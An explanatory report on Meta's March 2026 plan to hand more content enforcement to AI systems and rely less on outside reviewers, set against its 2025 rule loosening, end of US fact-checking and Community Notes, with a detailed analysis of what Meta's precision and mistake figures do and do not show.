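# Meta's March 2026 move to AI content enforcement and its 2025 content policy changes

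## What did Meta announce in March 2026?

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, has written rules, called the Community Standards, for what people may post there. Enforcement is its term for finding content or accounts that break those rules and acting on them, for example by removing them. Software and people have shared this work for years, and outside firms employ many of the people. On 19 March 2026, in a newsroom post titled *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take on much more of enforcement "over the next few years" and that the company would rely less on third-party vendors.

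Meta plans to deploy the systems across its apps only once it has seen them "consistently perform better than our current methods of content enforcement". The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quoted those words as a description of what the systems already do, but in Meta's post they describe a condition still to be met. Meta's evidence of current performance consisted of early tests, such as one in which an AI system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did.

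The vendors, which include Accenture, employ thousands of people who review content for Meta (vendor reviewers). Meta did not name the firms it would cut back on or say how many reviewers would go. RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors* noted that Reuters had reported the week before that Meta was also planning large layoffs of its own. Meta's *Detecting violations*, an older, undated page, lists over 15,000 reviewers working in more than 80 languages but does not separate employees from contractors. Meta expects the new systems to cover the languages of 98% of people online.

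Meta said AI will take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders constantly change their tactics. The case for using AI is more obvious for repetitive work than for scams and drug sales, where it departs from the company's earlier view. In *How Meta prioritizes content for review*, Meta (2024) counted novel and complex content among the cases in which people tend to make better decisions than technology.

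Meta said its Community Standards "aren't changing as a part of this shift" and that some human review will remain. Its own experts will design, train and evaluate the AI systems. The company promised that people would keep "a key role" in the most serious decisions. Its two examples were appeals when an account is disabled and reports to law enforcement. They do not include appeals against the removal of a single post.

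Meta presented the move as a continuation of earlier changes. It said it had reported "positive results" in 2025 from its efforts to make fewer mistakes and to concentrate proactive enforcement on illegal and the most severe content. Proactive enforcement is action on content that Meta's own systems find before any user reports it. The most severe content, which Meta calls high-severity violations, includes terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Meta said it had also told the public about experiments with more advanced AI, meant "to build on this progress".

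That passage refers to two earlier statements. One is a series of results from 2025, when Meta loosened some rules and narrowed its automated enforcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), published in May, reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved. In August, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75% on a weekly basis. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), published on 11 December, gave the first worldwide figures, which showed that about one removal in ten was a mistake.

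The statement about the AI experiments is a short item near the end of the same December document. Meta wrote there that the latest large language models had outperformed both its automation and its human reviewers at detecting celebrity impersonation. A large language model, or LLM, is a general AI model trained on large amounts of text that can judge whether a post breaks a written rule. In the December item, Meta had already used the phrase "over the next few years" and raised the prospect of less human review. It did not mention vendors, so the cut in outside reviewers was the main new commitment in March.

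The "positive results" therefore reflect the 2025 changes and are little evidence of how well the new AI systems work. Meta attributed the early drop in US mistakes to steps such as switching off error-prone automation and requiring more certainty before removing content. It described its LLM tests separately, as still in progress.

### How a post passes through enforcement

Suppose someone comments on a former classmate's Facebook photo that she is a liar and everybody should tell her so. This might be bullying or a joke between friends.

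Meta's software checks the comment when it is posted. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which European Union law requires, describes several kinds of tool that do this. Rate limits restrict how fast an account can act, which hinders bots. Matching software looks for copies of content that Meta has already found to break the rules. Neither will catch a newly written insult, so Meta uses classifiers for that. A classifier is a machine-learning model trained to score how likely content is to break a particular rule, and it can recognize previously unseen violations.

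After the classifier makes its prediction, a separate system decides how to act on it and can delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). The score above which a system acts is its confidence threshold. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), when the software predicts a violation with near certainty, it may remove the post without human review, while less certain cases go to reviewers.

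The comment about the classmate would probably get a middling score, since the words alone do not show how the two people get on. It may then stay up, because since January 2025 Meta has relied more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. If the classmate reports the comment, a person may review it, but software can also settle user reports, as Meta acknowledged in 2024. However, people review all reports of illegal content made under the EU's Digital Services Act. For these reports, the median time to action on Facebook was 9.2 hours in the first half of 2025.

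A comment that needs human judgment enters a review queue. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes how automation routes it to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, whether a user or a machine flagged it. Automation also ranks the waiting posts by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. By May 2025, LLMs had a small part at this stage, with Meta using them to take posts out of the queue when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rule.

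The reviewer, who may work for a vendor, then decides whether the comment stays. Reviewers get additional context for some cases and can pass hard ones to specialists inside Meta, according to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024). Meta also uses their decisions to train its software, so the reviewers whose work it now plans to reduce have supplied many of the examples its older systems learned from.

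If Meta removes the comment, it notifies the writer and may put a strike against their account. Enough strikes can lead Meta to restrict or disable the account, according to Meta's *Taking down violating content* (2024). The writer can usually ask Meta to review the decision. After Meta's final answer, the writer can appeal to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions. The classmate can also appeal to the board if the comment stays up. The board chooses its own cases and takes only some of the eligible ones, according to Meta's *How to appeal to the Oversight Board* (2024).

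Before the March plan, software already made most removals without a reviewer, though people still handled most of those that depend on context. In the European Union, Meta removed 23.8 million pieces of non-advertising content from Facebook between January and June 2025, and counted 19.3 million (81%) of these removals as automated. Excluding spam, the automated share was about 66%. It also varied widely between rules, and was 94% for adult nudity and sexual activity but 15% for bullying and harassment.

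### Precision, recall and prevalence

Meta's enforcement can fail in two ways. It can act against content that did not break the rules, which is called an enforcement mistake or false positive, and many such mistakes amount to over-enforcement. It can also miss content that did break the rules. Precision measures the first kind of failure, and recall measures the second.

A hypothetical service has 10,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules. Enforcement removes 80 posts, 60 of which broke the rules. Precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rules, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that enforcement catches, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Prevalence is the share of views that are of rule-breaking posts. If people view posts on the service 100,000 times, and 50 of those views are of rule-breaking posts, prevalence is 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000.

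Now the service raises its confidence threshold and removes only 50 posts, 45 of them correctly. Precision rises to 90% and wrongful removals drop from 20 to 5, but recall falls to 45% because 15 more rule-breaking posts stay up. If nobody sees those 15 posts, prevalence stays at 0.05%. If one of them spreads and gets 500 views, prevalence rises to about 0.55%. Precision can therefore rise while more harmful posts stay online, even if prevalence stays flat.

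Meta publishes precision and prevalence but no overall figure for recall. Its statistics appear in the Community Standards Enforcement Report, which was quarterly until 2025 and has been half-yearly since. The latest edition, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), gives average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Meta reports prevalence separately for different kinds of violation. Its *Q3 One Pager* (2022) put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.08%, or 8 in every 10,000 views.

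These reports also include content actioned, the number of items that Meta removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on. This number is hard to interpret alone because it can fall when people post less harmful material or when Meta catches less of it. The share of actioned content that Meta found before users did has a similar weakness. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Meta conceded that this share does not show what its systems miss, and called prevalence its most important metric.

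### The support assistant

On the same day, Meta launched its AI support assistant, a chat tool it had previewed in December 2025 in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). On Facebook, and later on Instagram, users can ask it to report scams, impersonation accounts or other problematic content, and can track their reports. It can also explain why Meta took down a post, set out the options for an appeal and track the appeal's progress. Meta's *Customer support* also lists these three functions. In these sources, Meta does not describe the assistant as able to decide reports or appeals. Separately, Meta said in December that people whose accounts it had disabled by mistake could get a decision on their appeal sooner through "AI assistance for eligible cases".

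### Three documents with one date

The newsroom post is one of three Meta documents dated 19 March 2026, and the only one that mentions vendors. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a page in Meta's Transparency Center, sets out the conditions for the rollout. Before an AI system makes real decisions, Meta compares the system's judgments with those of its most experienced reviewers. Each model must also meet "specific accuracy benchmarks", and Meta moves to what it calls "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology has consistently done better than existing systems in all tests. After deployment, Meta monitors every model for changes in performance. Users can still report content and appeal.

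The Transparency Center page is firmer than the newsroom post on appeals against disabled accounts, since it leaves the final decision to people. It is vaguer on what counts as better performance. Meta gave no figures for its benchmarks and did not say how it would judge a system that made fewer mistakes but missed more violations, or the reverse.

The third document, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), adds data for the last quarter of 2025. The rate of mistakes held steady, apart from what the company called "a very brief period" in which a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. Meta also said in this report that it had begun to deploy the new AI systems, whereas the Transparency Center page described it as still "experimenting" with them.

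Meta promised only that the AI plan itself would not change its Community Standards. It was still revising them that day. In the integrity report, it announced a new definition of "Violence Inducing Entities", under which it would remove content about QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, when signs of a threat accompany that content.

Finally, Meta disclosed that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, beginning with its next reports. Prevalence is an estimate based on labelled samples of content, so changes in labelling can affect it. In the same report, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work. AI labelling could shift the figures in a similar way, just as the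 new enforcement systems come into use.

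## What did Meta change in its rules and enforcement in 2025?

On 7 January 2025, about two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the US presidency, Meta announced that it would overhaul its content rules and their enforcement. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the plan in a video, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), and Joel Kaplan, its new policy chief, added detail in a blog post. Zuckerberg argued that complex moderation systems make mistakes and that Meta's were now making too many.

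Meta's 2025 overhaul changed what people may say on Facebook, Instagram and Threads (its text-based app), what appears in their feeds, and how the company looks for posts that still break its rules. Looser rules allow some posts that were previously banned, and lighter enforcement means that a post that is still banned can stay online until somebody reports it.

### Looser rules on immigration and gender

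Meta renamed its hate speech policy and rewrote much of it. The new version, Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, still forbids attacks on people because of characteristics such as race, religion, disability, sex and gender identity. It sorts these attacks into two tiers by severity. Immigrants, when someone attacks them for being immigrants, have protection only from the graver attacks in Tier 1. The policy's change log sets the old wording beside the new and includes these changes:

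| Subject | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calling immigrants thieves | Tier 1 violation | No violation, since "basic criminality" is now a Tier 2 insult |
| Calling people mentally ill | Violation for every protected characteristic | Violation, except when based on gender or sexual orientation |
| Comparing women to household objects or property | Tier 1 violation | No longer among the listed attacks |

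Users may now call immigrants thieves, but they may not say the same about a race or a religion. Meta also deleted the Tier 1 ban on comparing people to dirt or excrement. It kept a ban on insults about "dirtiness" in Tier 2, which does not cover immigrants as such.

The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) published examples from training material for people who apply the policy. The Intercept found some of the examples contradictory, though the policy's tiers explain many of the apparent contradictions. Meta marked "Immigrants are all thieves" as allowed and "Black people are all drug dealers" as prohibited. The tiers do not explain why it also allowed "Japanese are all Yakuza", because national origin is a protected characteristic.

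Meta also dropped its ban on plain statements of hatred or contempt, so the training material allowed "I'm a proud racist". Meta stopped classifying a common slur for transgender people as a slur. One example marked as allowed used that word about a 17-year-old girl in a photo. After publication, Meta told The Intercept that it had included this example by mistake and had meant to show a prohibited post.

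Meta's new rules let users argue that women should not hold military, police or teaching jobs, and let them say the same of gay people if they base the argument on religious belief. Users may also call for keeping people out of bathrooms, sports and certain schools based on sex or gender.

Meta deleted a statement from the policy's rationale that hate speech creates intimidation and may in some cases promote offline violence (Fortune, 2025). The policy still links harmful stereotypes to offline violence, although Schneider (2025) wrote in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* that every mention of it had gone. Meta also moved comparisons of Black people to farm equipment to its list of banned stereotypes, though Schneider listed them as newly permitted. Meta still forbids Holocaust denial, slurs and comparisons of people to animals or germs.

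These changes applied worldwide. Schneider noted that several kinds of newly permitted speech are illegal in most European countries, so Meta added a link for European users to request removal on legal grounds.

Kaplan defended the new rules by saying it was wrong that people could say things on television or in Congress but not on Meta's platforms. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told The Intercept that drawing such lines had always been political and that the new rules were no more neutral than the old ones. Her objection has some force because Meta loosened the policy unevenly. For instance, it still prohibits allegations of mental illness based on religion or race.

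### Fact-checking, Community Notes and political content

Since 2016 Meta had relied on outside organizations to check claims in posts. When they found a false claim, Meta labelled the post and often showed it to fewer people. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created, but he offered no evidence in the video. Alexios Mantzarlis, the founding director of the International Fact-Checking Network, disputed the charge in Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025). He argued that the American right shares more misinformation than the left, so even-handed checking would still flag more posts from the right.

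Meta's replacement is Community Notes, which lets users write short corrections or additions to posts and is borrowed from the social network X. Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025) describes how it works. A contributor writes a note of up to 500 characters with a link to a source, and other contributors rate whether it helps. The system compares their past ratings to find people who usually disagree, and publishes the note only if enough of them agree that it is helpful, so a simple majority is not sufficient. Meta started with X's publicly available algorithm.

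Meta began testing Community Notes in the United States on 18 March 2025. About 200,000 people there had signed up to contribute by the time it announced the tests. On 7 April Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and began to publish notes. The change replaced the people who judged claims and also removed a penalty, because a note does not reduce a post's reach as a fact-check could.

Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reported that Meta published only about 900 notes in the first six months. Over a similar period, it put fact-checking labels on roughly 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union. The figures cover different regions and compare notes with labelled posts, but such a large gap suggests that notes were not filling the same role as the labels. Notes can also be slow. Research on X cited by Jahangir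 found that a note took 15 hours to appear on average, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience.

Meta still intends to expand the system. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, the system had fully launched only in the United States, and tests were beginning in 16 Latin American countries. Fact-checking continues elsewhere for now. Meta also still removes some misinformation under its Community Standards, such as claims likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. Fact-checks led to labels and lower reach rather than removal, so ending them has little direct effect on how many posts Meta wrongly removes.

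The overhaul also brought back political content. Meta had stopped recommending political posts after users complained that they caused stress. Zuckerberg said people now wanted to see them again and that Meta would phase them back into all three apps.

### Fewer automatic removals

Meta based its case for lighter enforcement on an estimate of its own mistakes. In December 2024, it removed millions of items every day, and it estimated that one to two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large-scale spam attacks.

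Meta's estimate is a share of removals, while the 1% figure in Zuckerberg's video was a hypothetical share of all posts. He warned that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. Zuckerberg blamed the automated filters, but Meta did not separate mistakes by software from mistakes by reviewers, so it is impossible to tell from the estimate how far the filters were responsible.

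Meta's main change was to narrow what its filters look for. They had scanned for violations of any rule, but from January 2025 Meta would focus them on illegal content and high-severity violations, and would act on less severe violations only after a user reported them. Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reported that Meta had not specified which violations it considered less severe.

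Meta would also require much more confidence before its software removed a post. It planned to drop most demotions, in which it shows a post to fewer people because software predicts that it may break a rule, and to require more confidence for the rest. It assigned more staff to appeals and said that, in more cases, several reviewers would have to agree before a removal. Meta did not promise this for every removal, although FIRE (the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression), an American free-speech group, interpreted it that way. Meta had also begun to use LLMs for a second assessment of some posts.

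Zuckerberg called the change a trade-off and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff" in exchange for fewer wrongful removals. Meta thus accepted lower recall to gain precision. Waiting for reports avoids the mistakes a filter would have made, but leaves up violations that nobody reports.

It was hard to predict how much rule-breaking content Meta would miss. In *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online abuse, warned that Meta's plans could stop enforcement in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. The warning is best read as being about proactive enforcement, since Meta said it would still act on reports in those areas.

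The narrower scanning also does little about some of the best-known mistakes, because Meta's filters still scan for terrorism, a high-severity violation. According to a 2020 document cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, algorithms for finding terrorist content in Arabic flagged posts wrongly 77% of the time. The EFF also complained that Meta had indiscriminately removed posts containing "shaheed", an Arabic word close to "martyr". Higher thresholds or better software might reduce such errors.

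In May 2025 Meta reported the steps it had taken in the United States:

- It audited its automated systems to find those that made too many mistakes, and switched them off while it worked on improving them.
- It gave other classifiers additional signals to make them more accurate.
- It raised the confidence thresholds for automated removal.
- In some cases, it required more than one layer of review before removing content.

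The added signals in particular could improve precision without reducing recall. Meta did not say how much each step contributed to the fall in mistakes it reported at the same time. It also did not name the systems it had switched off, so outsiders could not tell which rules were no longer enforced automatically.

Meta made an exception for teenagers. It said it would keep looking proactively for the most serious harms to them and keep hiding other harmful content from them, including bullying, without waiting for a report.

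The March 2026 announcement builds on this enforcement work, but in it Meta did not mention Community Notes, the looser rules or the end of fact-checking. Meta promised not to change its Community Standards during the move to AI, so the new systems will start with the rules it had already loosened.

The rule changes still matter for judging Meta's results because they altered what counts as a mistake. Removing a post that called immigrants thieves was correct under the old policy but an enforcement mistake under the new one. Error rates from before and after January 2025 therefore measure Meta's decisions against different rules.

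### Political setting and reactions

Meta had reasons to seek better relations with Trump. In a book published before the 2024 election, Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison for any illegal interference. The US government was pursuing an antitrust case against Meta, and Brendan Carr, Trump's choice to chair the Federal Communications Commission, had attacked the fact-checking program. Platformer relayed a New York Times report that Meta executives told Trump officials about the overhaul in advance, while the fact-checkers learned of it the day it was announced. Trump called the changes "excellent" and said they were "probably" a result of his threats.

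In the video, Zuckerberg described the recent elections as a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech and promised to work with Trump against foreign governments that wanted more censorship. He also said Meta would move its moderation teams out of California and base US content review in Texas, where he said people would worry less about bias. Platformer pointed out that Meta had always had moderation teams in Texas.

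Politics probably explains the timing of the changes and why Meta chose to loosen its rules on immigration and gender. It explains the effort to reduce mistakes less well, since complaints about wrongful removals had come from several sides for years. A Meta spokesman told Platformer that the left had criticized the company for removing posts in support of Palestinians, while the right had objected to the removal of its own posts.

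Carr and Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, joined Trump in applauding the end of fact-checking, according to FOX 29's *Meta to stop fact-checking in the US on April 7*. Free-expression groups also welcomed the overhaul. FIRE, which disclosed that Meta had donated to it, said the changes closely matched its own 2024 recommendations, but it was uneasy about a social media company working with any government. FIRE also argued that automated flagging will always produce false positives, so human review is critical. That argument supports the January changes better than it supports Meta's later plan to have AI do more of the reviewing. In *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics* (2025), David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised both the looser rules and the effort to reduce mistakes.

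The EFF changed its view of Meta's plan within days. It first welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes, though it wanted Meta to keep professional fact-checkers alongside Community Notes. On 9 January, after reading the rewritten hate speech policy, it conceded that it had been wrong to judge the plan from what was essentially a marketing video. The EFF still thought that less automation and more appeals staff were good in theory. But it condemned the new rules, which it said singled out LGBTQ people, and later joined a campaign to reverse them.

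Other critics thought the new rules endangered people the old rules had protected. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ media advocacy organization, said the new rules would make Meta's platforms unsafe. The human rights publication OpenGlobalRights called the overhaul a retreat from Meta's commitments under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which ask companies to identify and address the harm they may cause.

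Platformer, a technology newsletter, spoke to ten current and former Meta employees, who expected the overhaul to increase harmful speech substantially. Platformer argued that cutting back enforcement could matter much more than changing the rules. One former employee said the classifiers Meta was switching off had slowed the spread of hate movements, and feared the worst effects would come outside the United States. The employee was thinking of Myanmar, where UN investigators found in 2018 that hate speech on Facebook had contributed to the violence against the Rohingya minority.

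The EFF and Platformer therefore disagreed more about the enforcement changes than about the rules. The EFF had spent years documenting legitimate speech that automation removed, and Platformer's sources had seen the abuse it kept off the platforms. Automation did both, and which effect was larger depends on how much harmful content the filters caught for each mistake. Meta did not publish that ratio for individual systems when it announced the change.

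### The Oversight Board's rebuke

In April 2025, the Oversight Board, which Meta funds, issued its first rulings since the overhaul. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board said Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and had shared nothing publicly about any prior check on the risks to human rights.

The new rules did not affect the outcome of any of the 11 cases. A majority of the board agreed with Meta that two videos disputing transgender people's access to women's bathrooms and sports should stay up. The board unanimously held that Meta should have removed three posts that supported violence during the British riots of summer 2024. Two shorter decisions covered Meta's errors in removing a drag artist's video over a reclaimed slur and leaving up a dehumanizing comment about people with Down syndrome. The board questioned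 why Meta's systems had failed to detect the comment.

The board made 17 recommendations. It asked Meta to assess how the new rules would affect LGBTQ people and immigrants, and to report its findings every six months. It also asked Meta to examine whether less automated detection would do more harm in some countries than in others, especially during armed conflicts. People in such countries may be harmed most if Meta waits for users to report posts, because a call for violence can spread quickly before anyone reviews it.

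Reuters reported that Meta at first welcomed only the rulings that left content up or restored it. Meta responded formally in June 2025 by updating *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), its page on the two transgender cases. It said it had assessed the risks before 7 January and had considered safeguards such as its other policies and user reports. It did not give the assessment's findings.

User reports are a weak safeguard in some cases that worried the board. For less severe bullying, Meta may require the target to report it, because an outsider cannot easily tell an attack from banter. The board suggested letting people name trusted contacts who could report on their behalf. Meta replied that this would be technically difficult at its scale and open to abuse, but promised to explore the options.

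Meta gave all four recommendations in the transgender cases the same formal status, "assessing feasibility". One recommendation was to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy, because critics say the term treats being transgender as an ideology. Meta said it would consider other wording. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* presented the reply as a refusal, and the word was still in the policy in November 2026.

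The board had also asked Meta to publish regular comparisons of Community Notes and fact-checking. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said contributors were reaching agreement faster, but it published no figures and was still assessing whether it could make the comparison. Meta is free to decline the board's recommendations. According to Jahangir, by December 2025 it had committed to carry out, or explore whether it could carry out, 80% of them, so that share can include tentative answers like these.

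## Did Meta's enforcement become more accurate in 2025?

Meta's own figures show that it made far fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States in 2025. They are weaker evidence that its enforcement became more accurate, meaning that the posts it removed were more likely to have broken the rules. Meta set out both to judge posts better and to remove fewer of them, and either change could reduce the number of mistakes.

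The figures changed in place and unit along the way, so they do not form a single series:

| Source | Period | Place | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, May 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2024 to end of first quarter of 2025 | United States | Number of mistakes | Down by half |
| Meta, August 2025 | Since the effort began | United States | Mistakes "on a weekly basis" | Down by more than 75% |
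| Meta, December 2025 | Third quarter of 2025 | Worldwide | Precision | Above 90% on Facebook, above 87% on Instagram |
| Meta, December 2025 | Third quarter of 2025 | Worldwide | Wrongful removals as a share of all content | Below 0.1% |
| Meta, March 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Worldwide | Rate of mistakes | Steady, except that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives |
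| Meta, 2026 | End of June 2026 | Worldwide | Precision | About 91% on Facebook, about 92% on Instagram |

The two American figures appear to be counts of mistakes rather than the share of removals that were mistakes. In May, Meta wrote that it had reduced "the number of mistakes we make in the United States". Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* pointed out that Meta did not explain how it had calculated the fall. The August figure is even harder to interpret because Meta did not say which weeks it had compared.

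Meta promised in August to publish worldwide measures of its enforcement mistakes, and did so in December. But it gave no precision figure for the United States then, and it did not update the 75% figure. Because the US figures stopped when the worldwide ones began, nobody outside Meta can link them into a continuous series.

### How Meta estimates precision

Meta cannot check every removal, so it estimates precision from samples. *Precision* (2025), a page Meta published with the first worldwide figures, describes the method. People label sampled content that Meta has acted on, in several languages, as violating or not violating. Two people may label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. The estimate of precision is the share labeled as violating.

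Meta says it expresses the result as a range with 95% confidence because a different sample would give a slightly different answer. In its worked example, where precision is 98% to 99%, Meta mistakenly describes 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items as "incorrectly identified as violating". It means "correctly", and the wording is correct further down the same page.

The headline figures come without these ranges, and the page does not give the sample sizes. For a random sample of 1,000 removals with 90% precision, the range would be about two percentage points either way, so a rise from 90% to 91% could easily be chance. For 10,000 removals, the range would be about 0.6 points either way.

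A larger sample would not fix the method's other weaknesses. Meta concedes that its labelers make mistakes and that the measure covers only "the majority" of its enforcement actions. The labelers also apply Meta's own interpretation of its rules, so if that interpretation is too strict, a removal that an outsider would call wrong can still count as correct.

Overall precision also depends heavily on spam, because Meta removes so much of it. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If a service removes 100 million items of spam with 95% precision and 5 million for incitement with 70% precision, its overall precision is almost 94%, even though three in ten of its incitement removals are mistakes. If spam removals then halve, overall precision falls to about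 93%, even though precision in each category is unchanged.

Meta avoids part of this problem when it counts mistakes. It measures precision separately for each kind of violation, multiplies each result by the number of items it acted on, and adds up the mistakes. When it has too few samples for one kind of violation, it uses the precision of a broader group.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals?

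The number of mistakes depends on how much Meta removes as well as on how precise it is:

mistakes = removals × (1 − precision)

The expression in brackets is the error share, the proportion of removals that are wrong. Meta acknowledges that mistakes rise when it acts on more content, even if precision stays the same. It follows that mistakes fall when Meta acts on less content at the same precision.

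Suppose 15% of removals were mistakes before the changes and 10% afterwards. The error share has fallen by a third, which is not nearly enough to produce a 75% fall in mistakes. Removals would also have to fall, to 37.5% of their earlier level. If the error share started at 20%, removals would have to fall to half. The table gives the level to which removals would have to fall, as a percentage of their earlier level, in these and some other cases:

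| Error share before | Error share after | For mistakes to fall by 50% | For mistakes to fall by 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 15% | 10% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 100% (no fall needed) | 50% |

These examples illustrate the logic and are not estimates of what happened. The 75% fall is for the United States, while the 10% error share is roughly Meta's worldwide figure for late 2025. Meta described its early steps as limited to the United States, so precision may have improved more there than elsewhere. Still, if removals had stayed level, a 75% fall would have required the error share to drop from 20% to 5%, or from 10% to 2.5%, a much larger improvement than any Meta has reported worldwide.

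Meta said in its May report that it had acted on less content across a range of policy areas, partly because of its effort to make fewer mistakes. It also reported a "corresponding decrease" in the amount of content that people appealed and that it eventually restored. This decrease could mean that enforcement became more accurate, but appeals and restorations would also fall if Meta removed less content and the same share of its removals were mistakes.

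SMEX, a digital rights group, argued that mistakes fell as a by-product of Meta proactively looking for fewer violations, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. This probably explains much of the fall in the count. The fall still matters, since a person whose harmless post stays up is better off whatever the reason. It was also deliberate, because Meta had chosen to switch off its most error-prone systems.

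Switching off a bad system can even raise precision without making any other system better. For example, a service might use two classifiers, one that removes 1,000 posts with 95% precision and another that removes 500 posts with 60% precision. Together they make 250 mistakes, and overall precision is 83%. If the service switches off the weaker classifier, mistakes fall by 80%, to 50, and precision rises to 95%, although the remaining classifier has not improved. The service also leaves up 300 rule-breaking posts that it would previously have removed.

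Meta's figures therefore do not show how much of any improvement came from better judgment, for instance through the extra signals it gave some classifiers, and how much came from removing its worst tools. This matters for the 2026 plan because Meta can remove those tools only once, and doing so is little evidence of how a new system will perform.

### How much did precision improve?

Meta estimated in December 2024 that one to two of every ten removals were mistakes, which corresponds to precision of 80% to 90%. If precision was 80% then, by the third quarter of 2025 it had risen by about ten points on Facebook, halving the error share there, and by about seven points on Instagram. If it was already 90%, Facebook had hardly improved, and Instagram was still slightly below the earlier figure for Meta as a whole. Precision probably rose somewhat, given that Meta raised its confidence thresholds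 and turned off tools it had found to be inaccurate, but the published figures alone do not establish this.

Meta may also have measured different things. Its December 2024 estimate excluded action against large-scale spam attacks, but Meta did not mention that exclusion when it described the newer measure. If the newer figures include those attacks, and Meta identifies them more reliably than other violations, including them would have raised measured precision without any real improvement. The looser rules also changed which removals count as mistakes, which makes the comparison harder.

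The worldwide figures since then are easier to compare because Meta has used the same name for the measure and published a method. By the end of June 2026, Meta reported average precision of around 91% on Facebook, close to the "more than 90%" of nine months earlier. On Instagram it reported around 92%, up from "more than 87%". If the earlier Instagram figure was close to 87%, the share of errors fell from about 13% to about 8%, or by more than a third.

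That is the clearest improvement in precision that Meta has published. Most of it probably came in the first half of 2026, because Meta said its rate of mistakes had held steady in the last quarter of 2025. Meta did not explain the gain in its main findings for that half-year. In March 2026, when Meta cited the "positive results" of its 2025 changes, it had published precision for only one quarter and had no earlier figure measured in the same way.

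### What "less than 0.1%" means

Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. This is a percentage of all content, not just of removals. Meta removed less than 1% of all content, and about a tenth of those removals were wrong.

The smaller figure is of little use to someone whose post Meta has taken down. It is a share of all posts, most of which are never at risk of removal, so almost any error rate would look small. A service that removed 0.15% of posts, half of them by mistake, could truthfully make the same claim as Meta, because it would have wrongly removed only 0.075% of all posts.

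Meta's enforcement mistakes are numerous in absolute terms. The *Cross-Policy Data* section of its enforcement report covers the volume of removals, precision and the number of false positives. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Nightingale's article for the news site The Post Millennial, reported more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter. Meta's written summary of the quarter includes neither number, so these counts rest on Nightingale's account.

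The only 90% figure in that summary is the share of Facebook removals that were correct. The summary gives no percentage for a worldwide fall in mistakes, so it also doesn't support a claim that they fell by 90%. The largest fall in mistakes Meta reported in its 2025 summaries was 75%, in the United States.

The press counts are at least consistent with Meta's other figures. If fewer than 10% of Facebook removals were wrong, 36.5 million mistakes imply at least 365 million removals. On Instagram, 16.2 million mistakes at an error share below 13% imply at least 125 million. These minimums total roughly 490 million removals, about 0.25% of 200 billion items, which fits Meta's figure of "less than 1%".

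The 0.1% figure is also easy to stay under. Since 0.1% of 200 billion items is 200 million, Meta could have made almost four times as many mistakes, and been wrong in about 40% of its removals, before exceeding 0.1%.

A rough check using the counts suggests that, outside the United States too, mistakes on Facebook fell more because Meta removed less than because its removals became more accurate. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* reports over 1.1 billion removals on Facebook in the first quarter of 2024. If the total was closer to 365 to 400 million in the third quarter of 2025, removals had fallen by almost two-thirds. The share of removals that were mistakes would have fallen by only about half, even if it began at the top of Meta's earlier range.

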